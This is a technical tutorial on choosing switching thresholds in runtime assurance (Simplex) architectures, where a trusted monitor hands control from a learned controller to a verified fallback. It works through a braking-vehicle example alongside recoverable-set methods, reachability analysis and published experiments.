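# Choosing and Documenting Switching Thresholds in Runtime Assurance

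## What a switching threshold is and what it decides

Runtime assurance keeps a system safe by monitoring an untrusted component and replacing its output when necessary. That component can be a human pilot or commercial software, but increasingly it is a learned controller, usually a neural network, that drives the car or flies the drone in normal operation. Engineers add three trusted parts: a monitor that tracks the state of the system, a simpler controller called the fallback, and a switch that sends one controller's commands to the brakes, motors or control surfaces. The trigger threshold is the value at which the monitor switches control to the fallback. It determines how close to danger the learned controller may take the system.

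Engineers accept this extra machinery because they cannot verify the learned controller in advance. Certification has traditionally meant checking, before a system enters service, that it behaves correctly in every state it can reach. In *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems*, Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues (2013) judged this check impossible for software that adapts or that reacts to a nearly unlimited range of surroundings. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) points out that changing a single pixel can drastically alter a neural network's output, and that the proof tools that work on small networks do not scale to those in a self-driving car. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) also consider complete verification of a realistic learned pipeline infeasible.

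With runtime assurance, the safety proof depends mostly on the parts around the network. The fallback may perform worse than the learned controller, but *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of NASA recommendations, requires it to be safe from any viable state in which the monitor might invoke it. Engineers can then retrain or replace the network without repeating the safety proof. Sources disagree on how much credit this earns. The aviation standard described below offers runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, whereas Brat and Pai hold that it removes none of the obligations on the monitored component.

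### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

The pattern began as a way to upgrade industrial controllers without stopping the plant. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated it on a vapour-deposition process used in semiconductor manufacturing. Lui Sha, a co-author, generalised the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes the result as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

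Sha illustrates the idea with a sorting program. Engineers have verified a slow sorting routine but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast one run, check in a single pass that its output is in order, and use the slow one if the check fails or a timer runs out. Apart from the timer, this system needs no threshold, because a list is either sorted or not. In control, however, Sha (2008) notes in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that it may be impossible to tell whether a steering command is correct, but that executing it is still safe if the resulting state stays within the simple controller's stability margin. The test therefore applies to the state the command leads to, and someone has to decide where the acceptable states end. In Sha's practical example, the Boeing 777, the newer and more complex flight controller should keep the aircraft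 inside the envelope that a second controller, based on the older 747's control laws, can stabilise.

Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin developed the concept of "run time assurance" for flight control around 2002, and an Air Force study by Clark and colleagues surveyed its methods in 2013. ASTM International published its standard F3269 for unmanned aircraft in 2017, then dropped "unmanned" from the title of the revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explained the revision in *ASTM F3269* while it was still in ballot. They call the switching threshold the "safety monitor trigger threshold". When the aircraft or the learned component exceeds it, the monitor switches to a recovery function, the standard's term for the fallback. Whoever sets the threshold must consider whether the fallback can still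 bring the system back, but they leave the size of the safety margins to the applicant. SAE and EUROCAE were still developing a joint process standard for the learned components themselves in late 2026, according to *GURU* (2026), which extends the Simplex pattern to a hierarchy of software agents.

### One decision cycle

In a simple example of how the parts work, a learned controller drives a vehicle towards a fixed obstacle, and the fallback's only action is to brake.

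| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Speed towards the obstacle | 10 m/s |
| Braking by the fallback, dry surface | 4 m/s² |
| Braking by the fallback, wet surface | 3 m/s² |
| Greatest acceleration the learned controller can command | 2 m/s² |
| Time between two decisions of the monitor | 0.1 s |
| Total delay before braking begins | 0.5 s |
| Largest error in the measured distance | 1 m |

Each cycle then runs as follows.

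1. Sensors supply the distance to the obstacle and the speed of the vehicle. A trusted input stage checks that the readings are valid and consistent with one another.
2. The learned controller proposes a command, which may be to accelerate. The fallback computes its own command in parallel, so that one is always ready.
3. The monitor compares the measured state with the trigger threshold.
4. The switch sends one of the two commands to the vehicle.
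5. The vehicle responds, and 0.1 s after the last decision the monitor makes the next one.

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, defines the comparison in step 3 exactly. While the learned controller is in charge, the monitor considers every state the system could reach within 2Δ under any commands, where Δ is the time between decisions. If any of these states lies outside the set in which the fallback can hold the system, the monitor orders the switch. Looking ahead only Δ would not be enough, because the next check comes Δ later and the fallback must run at least once before the system leaves that set. While the fallback is in charge, control returns to the learned controller only if the state lies in a smaller, stricter set. In all other cases, the current controller stays in charge.

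The phrase "any commands whatever" means that the only fact about the network the proof requires is the range of commands it can issue. For the vehicle, that is the 2 m/s² in the table. This makes the monitor pessimistic, since its threshold has to allow for acceleration toward the obstacle even if the real network has never done this. Some pessimism is hard to avoid when the monitor checks less often than the controller acts. In the drone program that Desai and colleagues use as an illustration, the untrusted controller runs every 10 ms and the decision module every 150 ms, so about fifteen unchecked commands can go out between two decisions.

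### Safe, recoverable and quiet

The safe set consists of all states in which the system violates no safety requirement. For the vehicle these are all combinations of speed and distance in which it has not hit the obstacle. The recoverable set is smaller. It holds the states from which the fallback can keep the system in the safe set from then on. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour: it has hit nothing yet, but no braking will save it, so it is inside the safe set and outside the recoverable one. (Their names differ. They call the larger set the "constraint set" and keep "safe set" for the states from which the controller can maintain safety.)

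A monitor that trips at the edge of the safe set is therefore often too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart. A wingman at just over 30 metres meets the requirement but may be closing too fast to turn, climb or descend in time, so an alarm at exactly 30 metres would only record the violation. The two edges coincide when a vehicle is standing still or moving away from the obstacle, since it can then recover however near it is, but they move further apart as the speed of approach increases.

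The recoverable set also depends on the fallback and the conditions in which it operates. On a wet road the brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of 4, so the set shrinks even though the obstacle and the learned controller have not changed. Engineers can find the set's edge by calculation or simulation. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) observe in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that overestimating the set is unsafe, while underestimating it makes the monitor switch too early and wastes the learned controller's performance.

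The monitor leaves the learned controller in control within a region inside the recoverable set. The outer edge of this region is the trigger threshold. If the threshold depends on several variables, such as distance and speed, it forms a surface in the space of states called the switching boundary. The margin is the distance between the threshold and the edge of the recoverable set, and it absorbs delay and error. Clark and colleagues define the delay part using a reaction time, the time between recognising the need for a switch and carrying it out. If the learned controller could take the system outside the recoverable set within that time, the monitor must switch immediately. For the vehicle, the margin must cover 0.5 s of delay and 1 m of measurement error.

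### Four kinds of number

Engineers use the word "threshold" for several quantities that have different units and rest on different evidence. The braking vehicle needs a boundary on physical states, measured in metres at a given speed. Engineers can derive this boundary from the mechanics of the fallback and prove it correct, as long as the underlying model holds. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses this kind of boundary. It takes over when the projected path of its own recovery manoeuvre would meet the terrain, with buffers added.

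Some dangers cannot be measured directly. If a camera network overlooks an obstacle, for example, there is no distance to compare with a threshold. Designers instead choose a cut-off for a score, such as the network's confidence or a measure of how unusual its input is. No law of motion connects a confidence of 0.8 with a collision, so the cut-off has to come from data. Zheng and colleagues insist that a threshold calibrated by testing is empirical evidence and does not become a formal guarantee when engineers build it into a monitor.

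A confirmation time is how long a threshold must stay crossed before the monitor acts. It prevents a single faulty reading from triggering the brakes. But the vehicle keeps moving towards the obstacle while the monitor waits, so a longer confirmation time requires a wider margin.

The condition for handing control back is also set separately. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the trigger condition clears, from latched ones, which wait for a release condition such as a fixed period or a human decision. An unlatched system could brake the vehicle until it is barely inside the threshold, return control to a controller that accelerates, and brake again a moment later. This rapid alternation, known as chattering, wears out actuators and disturbs passengers. Desai and colleagues reduce it by requiring the system to be in the stricter set before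 control returns. Other designs impose a dwell time, the minimum period for which the fallback keeps control. The drawback of a wide gap between the trigger and return conditions is that the slower fallback drives for longer.

### What each error costs

A missed detection is a needed handover that happens too late or not at all. Once the system has left the recoverable set, a switch cannot be relied on to prevent the violation, and the result is the accident the fallback was meant to prevent. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS rolled it level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At that rate of descent, a handover a few seconds later would have been too late.

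A false alarm is an unneeded handover, and its most obvious effect is reduced performance. Bansal and colleagues report that an earlier design, whose only response to an overlooked obstacle was a full stop, could slow a vehicle substantially even when the learned components had no fault. Unneeded handovers can also be dangerous, because a manoeuvre that is safe in open air may not be safe elsewhere. Auto GCAS must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, and its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions.

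False alarms can eventually cause missed detections, because people may turn off a system that interrupts them needlessly. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. The programme studied the problem in 1995 by having pilots dive at the ground and begin a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. From these runs, engineers derived the criterion that an automatic recovery counts as nuisance-free if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would just scrape the ground.

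For a given monitor, an earlier trigger catches more real dangers but also interrupts more harmless situations. The right balance depends on what the system does, and Hobbs and colleagues contrast the fighter with an elevator door. The door can injure someone if it fails to detect them, but reopening for no reason does little harm because the passengers can almost always take the stairs.

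## Find the states from which the fallback can still recover

Engineers have to find the edge of the recoverable set before they can derive a physical trigger threshold from it. In the braking example, a vehicle that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v stops after v/a seconds and travels v²/(2a) in that time. The fallback can therefore prevent a collision only if the distance d to the obstacle is at least v²/(2a). At 10 m/s, this minimum is 12.5 m on a dry surface and 16.7 m on a wet one.

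The limit is a curve over speed, and it steepens quickly.

| Speed | Distance needed, dry (4 m/s²) | Distance needed, wet (3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 3.1 m | 4.2 m |
| 10 m/s | 12.5 m | 16.7 m |
| 15 m/s | 28.1 m | 37.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 50.0 m | 66.7 m |

A monitor with one fixed distance for all speeds would need the distance for the highest speed. On a dry road, it would then stop a vehicle moving at only 5 m/s while the obstacle was still 50 m away. The distances in the table do not yet include the margin.

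The same limit can be written as a function, h = 2ad − v², which is zero on the curve and positive on the recoverable side. Hobbs and colleagues treat this problem with a = 1 and check such a function with a general test, Nagumo's theorem. Under mild conditions, a system that starts in the set h ≥ 0 stays there if h is not decreasing at any point where h = 0. While the vehicle brakes, d falls at the rate v and v falls at the rate a, so h changes at the rate −2av + 2av = 0. A vehicle that starts on the curve therefore stays on it and stops just touching the obstacle. If the learned controller accelerates at 2 m/s² instead, h falls at the rate 2v(a + 2) and the vehicle leaves the set immediately.

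Few real systems have such a simple formula. General methods search for a function that can serve as h, and they differ in how much of the true set they capture and how much computation they need.

### Lyapunov level sets

The original Simplex designs used a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the fallback's target state, positive everywhere else, and always falling while the fallback is in control. For a linear system under the fallback, ẋ = Ax, engineers can take V = x'Px, where x lists the deviations from the target state and P is a matrix. To find P, they pick any positive definite matrix Q (one for which x'Qx is positive unless x is zero) and solve A'P + PA = −Q. Since V falls along every trajectory, a system that starts with x'Px ≤ c stays in that region. The region is an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions, and engineers increase c until the region touches the edge of the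 safe set.

Hobbs and colleagues give a small example in which position x₁ and velocity x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1 and the fallback commands the acceleration −x₁ − x₂. The function V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂² falls at the rate 0.2x₁² + 2x₂², and the ellipse V ≤ 1 fits inside the square of safe states, covering about 69% of it. The ellipse leaves out some states from which the fallback can recover. For example, the fallback recovers without difficulty from the corner with position −1 and velocity 1, where V is 2.1, far outside the ellipse.

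In return, the monitor needs only a few multiplications per decision. The method becomes more conservative when the system is nonlinear or its parameters vary. Jäger and colleagues point out that a single V must then decrease for every parameter value, so the worst case determines its shape. For systems with polynomial equations, sum-of-squares optimisation can search for V automatically, but this requires moderate to heavy computation.

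### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves that the system stays out of the unsafe states. It doesn't have to prove convergence to a target, as a Lyapunov function does, because safety doesn't require it. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) requires a function h that is negative in every unsafe state and satisfies ḣ + σ(h) ≥ 0, where ḣ is the rate of change of h under the fallback and σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. So h may fall quickly while it is large, but it has to level off as it approaches zero. All states with h > 0 then lie inside the recoverable set. The vehicle's 2ad − v² meets both requirements there, since it is negative once the vehicle has passed the obstacle's edge and constant during braking.

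Finding h is the hard part. Damare and colleagues studied a microgrid, a small power network with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network regulates the solar inverter's voltage, and a conventional controller serves as the fallback. They start from a Lyapunov ellipse and use a sum-of-squares algorithm to stretch it into other shapes. The algorithm works only for polynomial equations, so they first used an exact transformation to rewrite the fallback's equations as polynomials. The certificates grew from 41 terms with one energy source to 92 with three. They also implemented an alternative that trains a small neural network as the certificate. A solver then either proves that the network meets the conditions or returns a counterexample for further training.

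One experiment measured how much of the safe range the method gives up, using a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage towards its limit of 0.4944 kV. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched at 0.4921 kV on average, about three control periods of 3.2 ms before the voltage would have crossed the limit. This margin is small, but the voltage always approached the limit from the same side and under the same constant command, so the certificate could be more conservative elsewhere.

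### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the whole set directly. It starts from a function l(x) that gives the distance to failure and is negative in failed states. The value function V(x) is the lowest l the system will ever reach from x if the controller does its best to keep l high and disturbances such as wind do their worst. (It shares only its letter with the Lyapunov function.) Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, writes it as

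V(x) = inf over disturbances, sup over controls, of min over time of l(x(τ)).

If V(x) is positive, the right commands keep the system safe when it starts from state x. The states with V ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube, from which the worst disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does.

For the vehicle, l is the distance to the obstacle and V = d − v²/(2a), the gap left once the vehicle stops. At 10 m/s and 20 m from the obstacle, V is 7.5 m on a dry road and 3.3 m on a wet one. This value is more useful than a yes or no, so *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) treats its magnitude as a safety margin.

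To compute V, a solver lays a grid over the state space, sets V = l and works backwards in time. At each step it solves

min{∂V/∂t + H, l − V} = 0, with H = max over controls, min over disturbances, of ∇V · f(x, u, d),

where f gives the motion of the system under control u and disturbance d. The solver lowers V wherever even the best control cannot stop the system from drifting towards a worse state, and it finishes when V no longer changes.

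*A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) notes that the computed set contains every set in which some controller can hold the system, so no valid certificate is less conservative. But the computation assumes the best possible controller, so the set can contain states from which a simpler fallback fails. In that case, engineers can either use the optimal control that comes with V as the fallback, or drop the maximisation and compute V under the fallback's own control law. For the vehicle, both options give the same result because full braking is already the best response.

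The computation needed to find this set grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With M grid points per dimension and n dimensions, the grid has Mⁿ points (*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, 2026). At 100 points per dimension, a two-variable problem has ten thousand points and a six-variable problem has a trillion. Engineers have usually computed the set offline, over minutes or hours, and stored it. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver fast enough to repeat the computation while a robot is moving. On a workstation graphics card, it solves a three-dimensional pursuit problem with 51 points per dimension in 8.9 ms. A four-dimensional problem takes 16 ms with 31 points per dimension but 222 ms with 51. The computation still grows exponentially, and above four dimensions Weekly and Bayen recommend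 splitting the problem up or using learned approximations of V, which are harder to certify.

A coarse grid can also make the answer wrong. In *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026), computing V for a six-dimensional vehicle model took over 115 hours and 2.4 GB of storage, even on a thinned-out grid. The controller that used V crashed before completing three laps because interpolation between the stored points was too imprecise. The paper proposes a rival method, which may bias the comparison, but the result is unsurprising given how quickly the number of grid points grows with dimension.

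### Growing the set from a small core

When a system has too many variables for a grid, engineers can start with a small set of states known to be safe, which Hobbs and colleagues call a backup set. For a car it can be the states at rest, and for a fixed-wing aircraft a safe circle in which to loiter. A state is recoverable if a simulation of the fallback from that state stays safe and ends in the backup set. This scales well because it follows only one trajectory, but the prediction becomes more sensitive to noise as the simulated period lengthens. The simulation also checks only separate moments, so it does not prove that the system stays safe between them.

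Engineers can find the core with contraction analysis and use Taylor-model reachability to make simulation results rigorous. Contraction analysis checks whether neighbouring trajectories move closer together. The Jacobian J(x) describes how a small displacement grows or shrinks at the state x. Engineers rescale it to J̄ = ΘJΘ⁻¹, where Θ'Θ = P, and require the symmetric part ½(J̄ + J̄') to be negative definite throughout a region. Displacements measured by P then shrink, and a system that starts in the region x'Px ≤ c stays there. This region is still an ellipsoid, so the method shares the conservatism of Lyapunov level sets, but a computer can check the condition for whole boxes of states and parameters at a time.

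Taylor-model reachability tracks all trajectories from a box of starting states at once. Enclosing the moving set in simple shapes such as boxes adds some empty space at each step, and the excess accumulates (the wrapping effect). A Taylor model instead encloses the set using a polynomial that can match its curved shape, plus an interval that bounds the remaining error.

### A robot with two fallbacks

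Jäger and colleagues combined these methods on a delivery robot that follows a path along a pavement and must stay within 1 m of it. The robot's state is its sideways error and heading error, and the path's curvature is a parameter that changes as the robot drives. Each fallback is a version of the same simple controller, which steers towards a point a short way ahead on the path.

They certify each fallback before use, in two stages.

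1. They sample curvatures and solve the Lyapunov equation for each, which gives a list of candidate matrices P. For every candidate, a binary search finds the largest c for which the contraction condition holds at all curvatures. The best result is the core region.
2. They divide the curvatures into narrow bins. For each bin, the program starts with the whole state space as a single cell and follows all trajectories from it for 3.5 s with Taylor models. If they all stay within 1 m of the path and enter the core, the cell joins the recoverable set for that bin. If not, the program splits the cell and tries again, down to a fixed depth. It also records the longest time that any successful cell needs to reach the core.

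One certification took about 100 minutes on a laptop. Two of the 24 settings were kept. With one, the fallback drives at 1 m/s and recovers from 752 cells at every curvature. With the other, it drives at 1.5 m/s and recovers from 664.

During operation, the monitor estimates which curvatures the robot could meet while recovering and intersects the recoverable sets for only those bins. The result is at least as large as the intersection of all the sets, so it can give the learned controller more room while the proof still holds. Similarly, the monitor for the braking vehicle can use the dry curve if it has reliable evidence that the road is dry, but if the road could be wet or dry, it uses the wet curve because the wet set is the intersection of the two.

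The gain depends on estimating the context correctly. The robot's monitor fits a circle to nearby waypoints. A wide window of waypoints smooths out noise but can underestimate sharp bends, which leads to missed detections. If the window is narrow, noise causes false alarms. The researchers used five waypoints on either side in idealised simulation and thirty on the robot.

In every cycle, the monitor predicts the state the proposed command will put the robot in and looks for a fallback whose set contains that state. If there is none, the fallback that passed the check in the previous cycle takes over. The other fallback can take over later if it recovers faster.

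The first tests simulated the same equations that the proof uses. The researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs, and the monitor looked one control period (0.05 s) ahead. The robot never strayed more than 0.982 m. With both fallbacks available, the monitor let it drift 0.439 m on average before switching, about 8% farther than the 0.406 m it allowed with the better fallback alone.

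The margin of safety disappeared under more realistic conditions. The researchers repeated the test in the physics simulator Gazebo, with wheel slip and sensor noise, and then on the robot itself. The table gives the largest deviation on circular tracks for each prediction time.

| Prediction time | Gazebo | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
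| 0.50 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

At 0.50 s, each fallback alone kept the physical robot within the limit, but with the two combined, the robot exceeded it on two of the three tracks. This happened when the monitor switched directly to the faster fallback. Only 0.75 s kept the robot within the limit in every configuration.

The proof is correct for its model, but the model omits wheel slip and actuator delay, so the computed set is too large for the real robot. A longer prediction compensates for this by triggering the handover earlier. Jäger and colleagues found the necessary length by trial, so this part of the threshold is based on tests. They propose adding slip and delay to the certification itself.

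In the final test, a neural network trained on recordings of a human operator drove an urban track three times with a prediction time of 0.60 s. The largest deviation was 0.41 m. Excluding activations at the start and end of the track, the fallbacks intervened three times in total, for about a second at most. Three runs are too few to reveal rare failures, and the circular tests had not included this prediction time.

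Over 81,749 cycles on the robot, the decisions took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, within the 50 ms control period. The researchers have not yet explained why the slowest decision took almost 150 times as long as the average one. A safety case would still need a formal timing analysis, because a decision could take longer than the slowest one observed.

### When the estimate is wrong

If the vehicle's monitor uses the dry curve on a wet road, it overestimates the recoverable set. It switches at 12.5 m, the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², and the vehicle hits the obstacle at 5 m/s. Using the wet curve on a dry road underestimates the set and triggers the fallback 4.2 m early, which shortens the learned controller's driving time by about 0.4 s. Engineers accept conservative methods because underestimating the set does much less harm than overestimating it.

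The computed recoverable set can be too large even if the model is perfect. Borquez simulated a small car whose main controller ignored obstacles, and computed the recoverable set for a fallback that can act at any instant. The simulated controllers could only change their commands every 0.1 to 0.4 s. When the monitor switched at the edge of the set, 5% to 11% of runs were collision-free. Moving the threshold outwards far enough to allow for the worst that could happen between commands raised this to between 67% and 86%. Borquez attributes the remaining collisions to the fallback also having to wait between commands, which the value function doesn't account for.

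Underestimating the set of recoverable states causes needless handovers. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a conservative set reduced the time the faster controller could drive, and a dwell time of 12.45 s then kept the fallback in control long after each switch. Better computation can recover some of the states that a conservative estimate excludes. In *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015) combined a reachability calculation made in advance with one made during operation, and the usable region for an inverted pendulum became 227% larger than with an earlier approach.

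*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) expands the set of known recoverable states during operation. When the learned controller proposes a command that would leave this set, the fallback takes over. The program then analyses the state that the command would have led to. If it can prove that the fallback could have recovered from that state, it adds the state and all those the fallback would pass through afterwards, so the same command causes no handover next time. If the proof fails, the program searches for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the known set. The fallback therefore keeps taking over until there is a proof, and the program analyses only states that the learned controller approaches.

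### Operating points that no fallback covers

A recoverable set may not include every state in which the learned controller is supposed to operate. The ASTM aviation standard addresses this with the concept of coverage. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that at every operating point, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and trigger a suitable fallback, and a fallback must be able to keep the system safe. ASTM defines monitor coverage as the union of the points covered by each monitor, and recovery function coverage as the union of the points covered by each fallback. The runtime assurance system covers only the points in both.

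The designer compares this overlap with the full intended range, expressed in the relevant dimensions, such as speed or sensor range. The designer must then develop another monitor or fallback for any part of the range that the overlap doesn't cover, or disallow operation in that part.

Suppose the vehicle's sensor detects obstacles only within 15 m. At 10 m/s, the vehicle needs 12.5 m to stop on a dry road, so it can stop in time. On a wet road it needs 16.7 m, so by the time the sensor detects an obstacle, braking can no longer prevent a collision. A longer-range sensor or stronger brakes would solve this. Otherwise, the designer has to limit the speed on wet roads to √(2 × 3 × 15), or about 9.5 m/s, and lower still to allow for delay and measurement error. This limit must apply to the learned controller before any obstacle appears, because the distance threshold cannot enforce it.

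## Turn the recoverable set into a switching rule

The edge of the recoverable set cannot serve as the trigger threshold, because the monitor acts only at fixed moments. A vehicle moving at 10 m/s on a dry road needs 12.5 m to stop, so at 12.6 m from the obstacle it is still inside the set. If the monitor leaves the learned controller in control, it cannot switch until 0.1 s later, when the vehicle is about 1 m closer and braking can no longer prevent the collision.

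The monitor therefore has to switch if any action of the learned controller could take the vehicle out of the recoverable set before the next decision. The worst action is to accelerate at 2 m/s² for the whole period. The vehicle then covers 1.01 m and reaches 10.2 m/s, from which it needs another 13.0 m to stop. This raises the threshold from 12.5 m to about 14.0 m, and on a wet road from 16.7 m to 18.4 m. For any speed v, period T, greatest acceleration u and braking rate a, the threshold is

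d = vT + ½uT² + (v + uT)²/(2a).

This one-step lookahead assumes that the brakes respond at once. The rule from Desai and colleagues looks two periods ahead, because the fallback also needs time to run, and would give 15.6 m.

A monitor that receives each command before it takes effect can use a less conservative threshold. The threshold is 13.5 m if the network commands constant speed and 12.5 m if it commands braking at 4 m/s². Maderbacher and colleagues write this version of the rule as a loop.

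1. Both controllers read the state and propose a command.
2. The monitor computes every state the system could be in at the end of the period if it carried out the learned controller's command.
3. If all these states are recoverable, the system carries out that command.
4. Otherwise, it carries out the fallback's command.

The states in step 2 include the fallback's internal mode, because a fallback with memory may be safe from a given position in one mode and unsafe in another. The loop requires the command to stay fixed until the next decision, so it would not work for Desai and colleagues' drone, where the controller can send about fifteen commands between two decisions. The methods below differ mainly in how they carry out step 2.

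### One unsafe rule and one wasteful rule

A monitor that ignores the recoverable set and checks only whether the predicted states are safe can let the learned controller move the system into a state from which a violation is unavoidable. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) show this with a three-state example in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*. The system starts in state A. The fallback would keep it there, but the learned controller moves it to state B, and from B both controllers lead to the unsafe state C. The monitor allows the move to B because B itself is safe.

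Looking further ahead does not solve the problem in general, because a longer chain of doomed states could lie between B and C. The braking vehicle shows the same effect. At 12 m from the obstacle, it already needs 12.5 m to stop, but a monitor that checks for collisions only one second ahead would not switch, because the vehicle cannot reach the obstacle in that time even if it accelerates.

The switching rule becomes safe if the monitor checks whether the learned controller's next state is in a recoverable set and switches to the fallback if it isn't. A system that starts in the set then stays there, because the monitor has checked every step the learned controller takes and the fallback keeps the system in the set.

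This rule can still block the learned controller when using it would be safe. Miller and colleagues change the example so that the learned controller leads from B back to A, while the fallback still leads from B to C. Only A is now recoverable, so the monitor never lets the learned controller act. Yet a system that always used the learned controller would alternate between A and B and stay safe forever. With a reward of 1 for each step under the learned controller, discounted by a factor γ per step, the recoverable-set rule earns 0, while always using the learned controller earns 1/(1 − γ).

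A network that could steer around the obstacle might also be safe at 10 m, but the monitor would take over earlier because the fallback can only brake. The better policy, however, depends on what the learned controller does in state B, so engineers who adopt it have to trust or model the network and repeat the analysis whenever they retrain it. The recoverable-set rule avoids this, but with some loss of performance.

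### Barrier-based Simplex

If the fallback has a barrier certificate h, the monitor can predict h instead of computing reachable states. Damare and colleagues call their version Barrier-based Simplex. From the current state x and the proposed command u, the monitor estimates the value of h at the end of the control period η with a Taylor expansion:

ĥ(x, u) = h + h′η + h″η²/2! + … + h⁽ⁿ⁾ηⁿ/n!

The derivatives are rates of change over time under the command u. Cutting the expansion off after n terms causes an error, which Taylor's theorem bounds by the largest possible value of the next term:

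λ(u) = max |h⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾| ηⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)!

The maximum covers all states within the system's operating limits, so the bound holds only if the system stays within those limits during the period. To ensure this, the designers tighten each limit by the most that its variable could change in one period. The monitor switches if ĥ − λ ≤ 0 or if the state lies outside the tightened limits.

For the braking vehicle, h = 2ad − v². If the vehicle accelerates at u, the first derivative of h is −2v(a + u) and the second is −2u(a + u). At 10 m/s on a dry road, with u = 2 m/s² and a period of 0.1 s, the first-order prediction is ĥ = 8d − 100 − 12, and the error bound λ is 0.12. The monitor switches when 8d falls to 112.12, which again gives d = 14.0 m. The bound is exact here because the second derivative is constant. In most systems the second derivative varies, and using its largest value makes the monitor switch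 somewhat early.

The published proof has a small gap. The condition uses the predicted value of h at the end of the period, but the proof treats that value as a lower bound for the whole period. The monitor could therefore miss a case where h dips below zero and recovers within one period. This is unlikely over the 3.2 ms periods of the microgrid that Damare and colleagues studied, but a designer with a longer period should check the minimum predicted value over the whole period.

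The microgrid experiments used a fourth-order expansion. With a neural network as the certificate, the monitor switched about two periods before the deliberately bad controller would have violated the voltage limit, compared with about three for the polynomial certificate. In 100 ordinary runs with a well-trained neural network controller, the monitor never switched. A search of 100,000 starting states found five that would mislead this controller. All five led to violations when the controller ran alone, and the monitor prevented every one. The method does not yet allow for noise or uncertainty in the equations.

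### Reachability computed at each step

A monitor can also compute the reachable states while the system runs. The 2016 journal version of *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design*, by Johnson, Bak and colleagues, starts from a recoverable region proved in advance. The monitor then computes where the fallback would take the system if it took over at the next decision. If every path stays safe and enters the proved region, the learned controller may continue, even if the system is currently outside that region. The researchers ran the computation on ARM processors and small AVR microcontrollers, the first time anyone had computed reachable sets for this class of system in real time on embedded hardware.

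Maderbacher and colleagues' program adds each state it newly proves recoverable to the recoverable set. They tested it on a simulated racing car. The program enlarges the starting state into a box so that each proof covers more than one state. Larger boxes require fewer proofs, but the proofs fail more often because a larger box is more likely to include an unrecoverable state. Over 15,000 control cycles, the smallest boxes led to 2,945 successful proofs and 123 uses of the fallback. Boxes four times as wide led to 803 successful proofs and 268 uses of the fallback.

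Computing the initial set took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. Testing whether to switch took about 10 ms, and a new proof took less than a second. A half-second proof would last five decision periods of the braking vehicle, so on a real vehicle the fallback would have to drive until the proof finished.

### Black-Box Simplex

All the rules so far need a fallback that engineers have proved safe over some region. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement. Their monitor always holds a stored sequence of commands that it has already checked. The sequence must be permanently safe, which means that the system stays safe while it carries out the commands and then repeats the last one forever. At each step:

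1. The learned controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback builds a candidate sequence that begins with this command and continues with its own plan for reaching safety.
3. The monitor checks the candidate by simulation, or by reachability analysis if the model includes uncertainty.
4. If the candidate is permanently safe, it replaces the stored sequence. If it is unsafe, or if the check does not finish in time, the monitor keeps the old one.
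5. The system carries out the first command of the stored sequence, and the monitor deletes that command unless it is the only one left.

For the braking vehicle, a candidate could be to accelerate for one period, brake for 26 periods and then stand still. The monitor would accept it at 14.0 m or more, so the method gives the same threshold as before. The method has an advantage when nobody can prove the fallback safe, for example because it is a neural network or solves an optimisation problem at every step.

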